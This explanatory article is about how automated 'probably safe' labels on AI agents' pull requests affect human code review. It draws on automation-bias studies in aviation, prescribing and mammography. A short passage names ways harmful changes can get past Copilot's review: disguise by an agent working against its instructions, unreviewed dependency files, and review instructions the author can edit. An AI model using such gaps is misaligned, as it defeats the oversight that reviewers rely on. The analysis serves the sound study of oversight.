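# Automated "probably safe" labels and human scrutiny of AI agents' work

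## How an automated safety label enters the review of an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by itself. In software, the task is usually to write or repair code. The agent submits its work as a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program that is reviewed before it merges into the version people use. In code review, a practice much older than agents, a second programmer reads the change, asks questions, and approves it or sends it back.

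The arrangement worked partly because code was quicker to read than to write. Osmani (2026) recalls in *Agentic Code Review* that a senior engineer could once read code faster than a junior could write it, whereas an agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than a person needs for a paragraph. Teams have responded by having software do part of the reading. GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, reports in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that its AI reviewer already takes part in more than one in five code reviews there.

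Before anyone reads the changes, software can also sort them, or an agent's individual actions, by how likely they are to do harm. This sorting is called safety triage. When a reviewer sees the verdict but still has to decide, the verdict is an advisory label, which marks a change as either risky (flagged) or probably safe (cleared). Most changes are harmless, so most labels a reviewer sees will be clearances.

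A reviewer who sees "probably safe" may look less carefully, even when the label is only advice, and some of the cleared changes may be harmful. Psychologists studied this problem in aviation and medicine long before coding agents existed. How much it matters depends on how good the triage is and how reviewers use the attention they save.

### From submission to merge

GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, has the whole sequence in one product. In an invented example, a developer asks Copilot's cloud agent for a page on which shop staff can download customers' orders. The agent writes the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request. The page works, but the agent has left out a permission check, so any logged-in customer can download everybody else's orders too. Every test passes because none covers that case. In GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*,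 Andrea Griffiths, a developer advocate at the company, describes faults like this one, in which the code compiles and passes its tests but is wrong.

The next step is a review by Copilot's code reviewer, a separate tool from the agent. The owners of a repository (where a project's code is stored) can have it review new pull requests automatically, and in August GitHub (2026) extended this to pull requests by bots, including its own cloud agent. Under the default setting, Balanced, three AI reviewers examine the change independently, and another model checks and combines their findings. Lite, a cheaper setting, uses four reviewers and a vote, while Max, the most thorough, uses eight reviewers. During the review, Copilot can also build the program and run tests or small scripts on it.

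When the combining step uses voting, a review without comments can mean that no model found a fault, or that too few did. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* that a bug only one reviewer spots can fall below the voting threshold. GitHub's illustration, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), has three AI reviewers, two real bugs and one false alarm. If a single vote is enough, the person sees all three reports. A threshold of two votes removes the false alarm, and a threshold of three also removes one of the real bugs.

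Copilot posts an overview comment alongside its detailed comments. Since 1 September 2026, the overview has included an approval assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes the assessment as an "at-a-glance read" and adds that it does not by itself count toward the requirements for merging. Suppose the models in the invented case overlook the missing permission check, so the change is assessed as ready to approve.

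A person now has to decide whether to approve the change. Many repositories require at least one approval before anything merges. Where that rule applies, the developer who gave Copilot the task cannot supply the approval, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, a guide from the agent's preview period. A colleague has to do it, and may know little about why the page exists. The colleague opens the pull request and finds passing tests, no objections and a favourable assessment. GitHub's documentation advises users to validate Copilot's feedback carefully and to add a human review, and the British Ministry of Justice's *Copilot code review* gives its developers similar advice. But an approval given after ten seconds still satisfies the merge rule. The colleague approves, the change merges, and the orders are open to every customer.

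Unless someone has configured Copilot to review every new push, it automatically reviews a pull request only once. The agent may then revise its code while the overview comment still shows an assessment of the earlier version.

### Advising, routing and replacing

Copilot's assessment is advisory by default. It adds information, and at least in principle, the same people read the same changes as before.

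A label can instead determine who reads a change or how thoroughly. Teams can also set this without an AI verdict. The rule described in GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) lets a team require two approvals from its security staff for any change to authentication files. By contrast, the Adaptive setting, which GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) introduced in November, rates each pull request's complexity and risk, then picks a review level of Lite, Balanced or Max. The level controls how much effort the machine spends, but it is also shown on each review, so a colleague who sees "Lite" learns that the software rated the change as routine. Whether this leads anyone to read less carefully is an open question. Osmani goes further and has agents triage the pull requests that strangers send to his open-source projects, which he says has changed how he spends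 his time.

In its strongest role, an automated label replaces the human reviewer. Administrators can switch on a setting that lets Copilot submit a formal approval, which satisfies the merge rule just as a teammate's would. The setting is off by default. A company can block it everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations and repositories, and repository administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, for example to let Copilot approve documentation but not payment code. Copilot's approval lapses if new commits arrive. Meta's automatic landing of low-risk code changes also replaces the human reviewer.

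The rules assign a label one of these roles, but reviewers can change that role in practice without changing any settings. A reviewer who opens flagged changes first and leaves cleared ones for later is using an advisory label as a routing label, and a reviewer who approves every cleared change unread is using it as a replacement for review. The records will still show a human approval each time. Similarly, people who answer many of the permission prompts that agents send before single actions may stop reading them.

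### How a clearance changes what people do

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search and checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of advice from hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes using such cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the automation did not point it out, like the absent permission check above. Following wrong advice is a commission error, which the colleague would make by insisting on a fix if Copilot reported a crash that cannot happen.

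A colleague who trusts a mistaken "ready to approve" label misses a problem that nobody pointed out and also follows wrong advice, which blurs the distinction between errors of omission and commission a little. It makes most sense to count such cases as omissions, because the damage comes from the missed problem.

Complacency is a related idea with a stricter condition. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a scale for measuring people's proneness to it, describes a person as complacent when they monitor an automated system less often than some proper rate and failures follow. The proper rate depends on the system's actual reliability, so someone who only occasionally checks a very dependable machine may be checking often enough. Reading time alone therefore can't show whether a person is complacent.

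Researchers also distinguish two responses to a warning system. Compliance means stopping, looking and acting when the system signals a problem, and reliance means relaxing when it signals none. One can change without the other. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, its owner soon stops responding to it but may still sleep soundly when it is quiet.

A "probably safe" label affects review mainly when the reviewer relies on it. It gives the reviewer nothing specific to check, so its only practical use is as a reason to do less. GitHub's engineers describe the same reliance when they write that if an AI reviewer misses real bugs, "nobody trusts its silence". The company also encourages such trust. Copilot now closes its own comments once a later commit has dealt with them, and GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) tells developers they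 can "rely on the open comments" to show what still needs attention. In medicine, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* shows both responses in an experiment where 120 medical students near the end of their degree prescribed medicines for nine invented patients on a simulated system. The software gave correct warnings about prescribing errors in some scenarios, incorrect support in others, and no support in the rest. Compared with no support, correct support cut omission errors by 38.3% in simple scenarios and 39.2% in complex ones, while incorrect support raised them by 33.3% and 26.7%. Students also complied with false warnings more than half the time. These were students in a simulation, and a warning about a particular drug is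 much more specific than a label on a whole code change. But the same pattern is worth looking for in code review, with fewer missed errors when the software is right and more when it is wrong.

Reviewers still have good reason to give some changes less time than others. Imagine 1,000 changes, 20 of them harmful, and a triage that flags 16 of the 20 along with 98 of the harmless ones. One in seven of the 114 flagged changes is harmful, compared with about one in 220 of the 886 cleared ones. A reviewer with limited hours who reads both groups equally closely spends most of that time on changes that are rarely harmful. People seem to know this. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review of research on trust in machines, notes that users under heavy workload often consciously decide to rely on automation they know to be imperfect. Less scrutiny of cleared changes is to be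 expected and, up to a point, sensible. It becomes a problem when the reviewer cuts back further than the triage's accuracy justifies, or doesn't put the saved time to good use.

### When labels raise the number of harmful changes caught

Whether the trade pays off comes down to four rates. Let r be the triage's catch rate, the share of harmful changes that it flags. Let h be the reviewer's catch rate without any labels. With labels, the reviewer catches a share f of the harmful changes among the flagged and a share s of the harmful changes among the cleared. The triage sends a fraction r of the harmful changes into the flagged pile and the remaining 1 − r into the cleared pile, so reviewers catch r·f + (1 − r)·s of them in total. Labels help only if

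r·f + (1 − r)·s > h.

In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 20 of them harmful, we assume that reviewers without labels catch 60% of the harmful ones (h = 0.6), or 12; with labels, they look more carefully at flagged changes (f = 0.8) and less carefully at cleared ones (s = 0.3). All these numbers are invented.

| Triage catch rate r | Harmful changes flagged | Caught among the flagged | Harmful changes wrongly cleared | Caught among the cleared | Total caught |
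|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | – | – | – | 12 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 12.8 | 4 | 1.2 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 9.6 | 8 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 6.4 | 12 | 3.6 | 10 |

The reviewers behave the same way in all three rows with labels. Only the triage differs, and this determines whether their behaviour leads to two more catches or two fewer. The gains and losses cancel out at r = 0.6.

Rearranging the inequality shows where the gain and the loss come from:

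r·(f − h) > (1 − r)·(h − s).

The left side is the extra detection on flagged changes, and the right side is the lost detection on wrongly cleared ones. The break-even catch rate is (h − s)/(f − s). The prescribing experiment measured both differences, if correct support counts as a flag and incorrect support as a wrong clearance. By its figures, the software would have to catch about 47% of errors in simple scenarios and about 41% in complex ones to break even. The rate is probably higher for code labels, because a bare "risky" label on a change of several hundred lines reveals less about the fault than a warning that names the drug.

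If f stays at h, the left side is zero and any fall in s is a net loss, however good the triage. With r = 0.8 and s = 0.3 as before but f stuck at 0.6, the reviewers catch 10.8 harmful changes, fewer than the 12 they would have caught without triage. To avoid this loss, reviewers have to give the flagged changes the attention they withdraw from the cleared ones. If a reviewer normally gives each of the 1,000 changes five minutes and cuts the 886 cleared ones to three, each of the 114 flagged changes can have 15 more minutes. A team that instead uses the time to merge more code or go home earlier will miss more harmful changes in the cleared group without catching more in the flagged group.

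Extra time may not raise f if reviewers stop believing the flags. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, which tested warning sounds on people watching for road hazards, found that drivers ignored the cues once the experiment included false alarms. Other driving studies it discusses found similar compliance across different false-alarm rates, so the size of this effect is unsettled. Still, a triage that raises r by flagging half of everything could easily lower f.

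When a label replaces the reader, s is zero and the formula's requirement becomes r·f > h. In the invented example, the triage must then catch more than 75% of harmful changes. At r = 0.8 the total caught is 12.8, slightly better than when people read everything without labels, and nobody has to read the 886 cleared changes. This is a respectable argument for letting Copilot approve some changes by itself, but it depends on r being as high as the team thinks and on reviewers doing better on the changes that remain.

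The formula simplifies by comparing s with the overall h, as if unaided reviewers would catch wrongly cleared changes as often as any others. Faults that the software misses may well be harder for people to catch too, in which case some of the gap between h and s reflects difficulty rather than lost scrutiny. An experiment can separate the two by showing the same harmful changes to some reviewers with a clearance and to others without one. Catch rate on planted or known defects is therefore the best measure of scrutiny. Reading time, number of comments and approval rate are weaker evidence, because a reviewer can work quickly and still judge a change correctly.

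### How high is r in practice?

GitHub has published figures roughly comparable to r, though they measure something slightly different. The company estimates that Copilot found 57% of real issues on Lite, 61% on Balanced and 67% on Max, as Pogorelec reports. In the invented example, reviewers using labels would catch about 11.7, 12.1 and 12.7 harmful changes at those rates, compared with 12 without labels. Small differences between settings would therefore determine whether labels raise or lower the number caught.

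The figures concern Copilot's comments on individual issues, many of them minor, and not the approval assessment. They are also probably too high. According to the post that Releasebot reproduces, the engineers compared Copilot's findings with issues that other agents or people had identified, so the calculation leaves out any bug that everyone missed. If people began to read cleared changes less carefully, they would find fewer of the bugs that Copilot had missed, and its estimated catch rate would go up. User feedback has a similar weakness, because the option to report a wrong approval assessment, which came with GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) of 6 November, is of little use to a reviewer who skimmed the change and noticed nothing.

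These figures are all averages over ordinary mistakes. A human attacker, or an agent working against its instructions, will make a harmful change look harmless, and r for such changes may be far lower. Running more AI reviewers helps less here than it would if their misses were independent, because a change that falls in a model's blind spot can get past every run. GitHub's engineers calculate that if one reviewer has a 60% chance of finding a bug, there is a 94% chance that at least one of three independent reviewers finds it. They also observe that each model has blind spots and that repeated runs bring diminishing returns after the third.

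Some harmful changes can get past Copilot without any attempt to fool the model. Copilot does not review dependency files such as package.json, which list the outside code that a program pulls in, so it would not check a harmful package added there, although its overview does list the files it skipped. Copilot also takes a repository's custom review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes. GitHub offers this as a convenience for testing new instructions, but it also lets the author of a pull request alter the reviewer's instructions in the same submission. A careful human would see the altered file. If some form of disguise lowers r to 0.1 and reviewers keep treating labels as before, they catch 7 of the 20 harmful changes. Unaided reviewers would probably also catch fewer than 12 if the changes were disguised, but they would not have a clearance as a reason to move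 on.

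## Pilots and students monitoring instruments with an automated aid

By the early 1990s psychologists suspected that pilots paid too little attention to instruments that a machine also monitored, and they tested this with simulated flights. The tasks are not much like code review, but an experimenter who controls the simulator can measure how much worse people perform when automated help fails.

### Faults that the automation missed

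In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic routine dealt with engine faults. The routine sometimes failed, and the volunteers had to notice when it did. It handled a constant share of the faults for some volunteers and a varying share for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than the others. When monitoring was their only task, volunteers detected failures very efficiently with either routine.

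So the effect occurred only when people had other tasks to do, and it was stronger when the automation performed steadily. A reviewer with a long queue and a triage tool that does about equally well every week works under both conditions. But comparing steady with varying automation doesn't show whether people would have caught more problems with no automation.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge needle drifted into a red zone. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't respond. The flights included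 100 waypoint and gauge events in total.

Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and displayed the action to take. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid was correct on 88 events, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
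| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce. Students without it missed 3% of the same events. Because the events were identical, the difference can't come from the aid's having missed the harder ones. (The report's discussion puts the aided students' accuracy on these six events at 65%, but its own average gives 59%.)

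The students underestimated the aid. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They expected it to miss nearly one event in five, yet they still didn't look often enough to catch those events themselves. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds. Individuals also varied widely. Nine of 39 followed all six wrong instructions, and one followed none. Bancilhon, Siqi-Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search*, have since studied such differences in reliance on AI cues in tasks like airport screening.

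Students still got five more events right out of 100 with the aid, because the gains on the 88 correctly announced events outweighed the losses on the other twelve. A correct announcement raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points, while a missed announcement lowered it by about 38. At those rates, and leaving wrong instructions aside, the aid had to announce about 75% of events for the gains to offset the losses. That threshold is well above the 41% and 47% implied by the prescribing experiment, mainly because the students did well unaided and the aid had little to add. The calculation is rough because it assumes that people would behave the same way with a much worse aid, when they would probably watch a bad one more closely.

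Skitka found no evidence that students with the aid redirected their attention to anything useful. They did no better at the joystick task than students without the aid, and they reported the same effort and difficulty.

### Reminders, a second person and accountability

Skitka's group then tried several obvious remedies at once. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the results in 2000, and the numbers are in the NASA report. All 144 students had the imperfect aid, and they flew four flights, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and responded to events, while the other helped monitor them and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

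Students received one of three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group also learned that they had to check, and studied omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students in each group saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

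On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and neither the training, the reminder nor the second person made a significant difference. They followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Only the explanation of the two errors reduced this number, to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 after the order to check.

It isn't surprising that "Verify" failed to prevent omissions, since it appeared only with an instruction, and the aid gave none for events it missed. A code label is different because a clearance is itself a message and can carry a warning. But the reminder also failed when it appeared beside a wrong instruction, and so did the order to check. GitHub's advice to validate Copilot's feedback carefully is a similar remedy, but a weaker one because it is in the documentation.

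The result for pairs suggests that requiring two approvals on sensitive changes may help less than teams expect. If both reviewers see the same "probably safe" label, both may check less carefully because of it, and each may also rely on the other. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit from a second person, and its co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, though most second reviewers have other work too.

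Holding people accountable has worked better, though the results are mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of aircraft with electronic displays. Holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a clearer effect in another experiment from 2000, with students. Those who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds.

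The two results may differ because working pilots already feel answerable for what they do, so an experimenter's demand adds little. It may also matter what people have to answer for. A manager who asks reviewers about defects they missed is holding them accountable for accuracy, while one who asks why the queue is so long is holding them accountable for speed. Neither experiment involved a queue, so this is a guess about code review.

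### How Meyer separated reliance from compliance

In most of these experiments the aid made both kinds of mistake, which makes it hard to tell what people learned from each. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, proposed that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, compliance and reliance. In the experiment, students did a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production process, with a warning indicator that was either on or off. Meyer varied how informative the warnings were, but the students adjusted only partly and kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end.

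An experimenter has to vary two properties of the alarm independently to test whether compliance and reliance are separate. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real, which is all a person needs to know after hearing one. The negative predictive value is the share of silences during which nothing is wrong, which is all a person needs to know when no alarm sounds. If the two responses are separate, compliance should change only with the positive predictive value and reliance only with the negative.

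Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2013) tested this in *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* and found that the two responses were only partly independent. Compliance depended only on the positive predictive value, while reliance depended on both the positive and negative predictive values. People therefore relaxed less when the system was silent if it also gave many false alarms, even when its silences were no less trustworthy.

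In the invented example of 1,000 code changes, the triage has a positive predictive value of 14% and a negative predictive value of 99.5%. Reviewers would see about six false flags for every real one. Meyer and colleagues' result suggests that this could make them warier of the clearances as well. They would then be somewhat more likely to catch wrongly cleared changes, but would spend more time on harmless ones. If the triage raised fewer false flags, its flags would be more reliable, but reviewers might be less suspicious of its clearances.

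Reviewers also discover false flags sooner than wrongly cleared changes. Someone who investigates a false flag finds out within minutes that it was false, but someone who approves a wrongly cleared change may not find out for months, if ever. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that an alarm's silence signals "all is well" and that people depend on it less as the miss rate rises. People can only adjust in this way if they notice the misses.

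### Alarms with more than two levels

A triage score can have more levels than flagged and cleared. Researchers have tested this idea with likelihood alarms, which show how probable a fault is. Bustamante and Bliss found that people with these alarms responded to fewer signals overall but to more of the real ones, especially under high workload.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared alarms with two, three and four levels. Forty-four master's students ran a simulated chemical plant. They calculated orders for chemicals while containers of the finished product passed a checking station, and they had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container. They could not inspect the containers, so they relied on the alarm alone. Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty. All three systems showed green for the same 32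 containers and differed in how they divided the remaining 68.

| System | Signal | Number of signals | Share that were real faults | Containers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

With four levels, students treated yellow almost exactly like green, so in practice it worked as a "probably fine" label, even though the message beside it was a mild warning ("potentially too high"). About six of the 34 yellow containers were faulty. Students with more levels made fewer wrong decisions in total, but only because they made fewer unnecessary repairs; they missed just as many faults.

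Ignoring yellow was sensible under the scoring rules. Missing a fault and making a needless repair each carried a two-point penalty, so a repair was worthwhile only if a fault was more likely than not. Code review has different stakes, because a security hole usually does far more harm than an unnecessary review. But a flagged change in the invented example has a 14% chance of being harmful, which is lower than the 18% chance of a fault when the signal was yellow. Reviewers who apply the students' rule of thumb would therefore skip the flagged changes too.

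Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that their students had treated the four levels as two, divided between yellow and amber. The Berlin laboratory later tested a two-level alarm with its threshold at that point. Students using it missed fewer faults than students using any of the other systems, although the alarm stayed green for more of the faulty containers. Students believed its red light and acted on it nearly every time.

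Wiczorek and Manzey had earlier studied how graded signals affect checking in the same simulated plant. Some participants could press a button to see a container's raw data before deciding. With a two-level alarm, they checked 92% of the red signals. With three levels, they checked 92% of the yellow signals but only 37% of the red ones, and responded to most of the other red signals by making a repair straight away. They also completed more orders for chemicals with three levels, without making more mistakes on the containers.

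People moved their checking to the uncertain cases and used the time they saved, which is the result a designer of triage labels would hope for. But the researchers counted checks only after yellow and red signals. They did not report how often anyone opened a green container, which is the closest match to a change marked "probably safe".

### Is less checking a mistake?

In their 2010 review of this literature, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias both come from how people allocate attention. Someone with several tasks attends mostly to the manual ones and less to the automated one. Because the automation is usually right, checking it less usually does no harm, which reinforces the habit. This can happen without a conscious decision, and the person may even look at the correct reading without taking it in. Parasuraman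 and Manzey concluded that the problem affects experts as well as novices, and that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent it.

The account fits the 1993 finding that people monitored well when they had no other task. It also explains why orders to verify had so little effect in the crew experiment. The students knew the aid could be wrong, but this did not change where they looked.

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machines, objected to calling this behaviour complacent. He argued that an ideal monitor checks each instrument according to how often it goes wrong and how serious a miss would be. Even an ideal monitor will miss a brief fault that occurs while it is looking elsewhere, so a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. Researchers would have to show that the person looked less often than the ideal monitor would. Parasuraman and colleagues had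 measured detections in 1993, but people can miss a fault even when they look as often as they should.

The invented code example shows how strong Moray's point can be. Reading all 886 cleared changes for five minutes each takes about 74 hours. If reviewers catch 60% of the harmful ones, they find 2.4 of the four, or one for every 31 hours of reading. Reading the flagged changes with the same care finds one about every hour. Whether 31 hours of reading is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. It may be if the catch stops a leak of every customer's orders, but not if it stops a crash on a page that few people visit. A reviewer who skims the cleared changes could therefore be following the best available policy and still approve a very harmful change.

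Later researchers measured checking directly. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey recorded which readings people opened before accepting an automated diagnosis, and found that they opened fewer than full verification required. That is a demanding standard, and a person with other work might reasonably check less. In *RelEYEance*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes during an AI-assisted monitoring task and used the data to model how far each person relied on the AI. They argue that outcomes alone may not show whether users properly verify the AI's messages. Eye tracking could also show which lines of a cleared change a reviewer looked at, although, according to Parasuraman and Manzey, looking is not always enough.

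Skitka's experiment is harder to explain as optimal behaviour. Checking a gauge took only a moment, the students believed that the aid missed nearly a fifth of events, and they tracked no better when they paid less attention to the gauges. They may have used some of that attention to respond correctly to announced events, where they did improve. But catching two more unannounced events in over an hour of flying seems unlikely to have made them much worse at their other tasks.

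The dispute matters mostly for choosing a remedy. If reviewers check less than the triage's accuracy warrants, showing them its misses or holding them accountable could help. If they already check about as much as is worthwhile, the remaining misses result from limited time, and a team can reduce them only with better triage, quicker checks or more reviewers.

### Reading code instead of gauges

The flight experiments are strong evidence that people can miss a problem they would otherwise have caught because an aid did not flag it, and that warning them the aid is fallible does not prevent this. There is no obvious reason why programmers would be exempt, though the size of the effect might differ for them.

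A person can get a definite answer from a gauge at a glance, but a reviewer looking for a missing permission check may have to open several files and work out who is supposed to see what. This extra work makes it more tempting to treat a clearance as a reason to stop. People in the Berlin plant checked nearly every uncertain container, but they only had to press a button and see whether a picture had 15 marks or 16, which is less work than verifying a clearance.

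On the other hand, an aid can lower reviewers' detection rate by less, because they catch fewer problems without one. Skitka's students caught 97% of the critical events unaided, so a distracting aid could lower their rate a lot. If unaided reviewers catch 60% of harmful changes, as in the invented example, a clearance can lower that rate by at most 60 percentage points, and good flags can raise it by up to 40, compared with 3 for the students. The prescribing experiment, where correct warnings helped more, may be closer to code review in this respect.

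The gauge task also had a time limit that code review lacks. A gauge in the red zone reset itself after ten seconds, so a student who was looking at the joystick target could miss it entirely, whereas a pull request stays open until someone decides. Some of the laboratory misses were probably lapses of timing that don't occur in review. A reviewer who misses something has usually either chosen to stop reading or read the faulty line without seeing what was wrong. Both could become more common after a "probably safe" label, but an experiment with gauges can't show by how much.

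Skitka's aid also never stated that all was well. When it failed to announce an event, the students had to infer from its silence that they had nothing to do. A "Ready to approve" label states that inference explicitly and applies it to one particular change. That could make the effect stronger, or it could remind a sceptical reviewer that a machine has made a judgment that might be wrong.

Finally, the experiments gave participants far more practice with faults than most reviewers get. Participants met six silent failures in 100 events, or 30 faulty containers in 100, and rarer targets are harder to find with or without a label. The flights also lasted little more than an hour in total. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that people check less after uneventful experience, months of correct clearances should reduce checking more than any of these sessions could.

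## Radiologists reading scans that software has marked or cleared

Breast cancer screening resembles code review more than watching gauges does. A radiologist searches a complicated image for a fault that is usually absent, and has no instrument that gives the right answer. In Sweden, radiologists find about five cancers for every 1,000 women they screen. European programmes normally have each woman's breast X-rays (mammograms) read by two radiologists, who recall her for further tests if something looks suspicious. Older software, called computer-aided detection, marks suspicious areas on the image. Newer AI systems can also give the whole scan a risk score. With either kind, a radiologist might assume that an unmarked scan is normal.

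### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave mammograms to two separate groups of readers, one with the software's marks and one without. Some of the scans showed cancers that the software had missed. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, report from that study that readers caught 46% of these cancers without the software and 21% with it.

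The unaided rate of 46% suggests that the unmarked cancers were hard for people to find too, but both groups read scans of the same ones. A difference in skill between the groups might explain some of the gap.

A newer British experiment removes that doubt by using the same readers twice. For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten readers from the national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The ten read 60 mammograms unaided and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers had chosen scans on which the AI often went wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 scans without cancer. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

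When the AI raised a false alarm, the readers correctly passed 39% of those healthy scans, compared with 21% unaided. They did better perhaps partly because the marks came with scores, and a low score can reassure. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal scan on which the AI marked three areas, scoring two of them 35 out of 100 and the third 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on this scan without the AI, but two did so with it. The students in the Berlin plant treated a yellow light in much the same way.

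The order of the readings could explain part of this. Everyone read unaided first, so if the readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms whatever the AI marked.

### Where the radiologists looked

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers, who interpreted the lower rate as reduced search effort. They found no change in fixations when the AI was right.

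Fixations fell far less than catches did, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided that it was harmless. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a 2023 paper on laboratory experiments, separates finding a mass from deciding what it is. In one of its experiments, people more often mistook a cancer for a benign mass when the software's cue was wrong, although the same laboratory has not found this every time. If a clearance partly affects how people judge what they see, a reviewer may read the faulty line of code at the usual speed and still let it through, and a manager who tracked only reading time would notice very little.

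Reading time varied with the number of marks. Taib's readers spent a median of 25 seconds on scans with no marks and 34 seconds on scans with four or more, according to AuntMinnie. These were different scans, though, and the heavily marked ones may have had more to examine.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 eye-tracking study by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, found a much larger benefit from AI. Twelve radiologists read scans from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With the AI, their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They took about 30 seconds per scan either way, but with the AI they looked at the area around a cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%.

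So the radiologists paid more attention to the marked areas and less to the unmarked tissue. This helps as long as the cancer is usually in a marked area, but Taib and colleagues had filled their test with cases in which the software had not marked the cancer.

### When the verdict is "Normal"

In these mammogram studies, a missing mark was the only sign that the software had found nothing. Bernstein and colleagues instead put the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" in the corner of each image, and an experimenter read the result aloud. Of the radiology experiments, this one is the most similar to putting a "probably safe" label on a code change.

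Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they believed they were testing real AI programs, but the researchers had made up the verdicts. Four patients with cancer received a false "Normal" and eight without cancer received a false "Abnormal". The other 78 verdicts were right. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had realized the AI was fake, so the results come from five.

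| Session | Cancers missed among the 4 false "Normal" scans | Needless CT scans among the 8 false "Abnormal" scans |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI verdict kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI verdict deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI verdict kept on file, suspect area boxed | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Each session had only 20 readings, with five radiologists each reading four scans, and the percentages are estimates from a statistical model. The plausible range for the 33% estimate is 22% to 47%. Even so, the radiologists missed significantly more cancers in each of the three AI sessions than in the session without AI.

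These radiologists had reason to suspect disease, because the researchers had told them that the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75 and that the set contained an unusual amount of disease. Working unaided, they ordered CT scans for about half of the eight healthy patients. Even so, false "Normal" labels led them to send home patients whose cancers they had spotted before.

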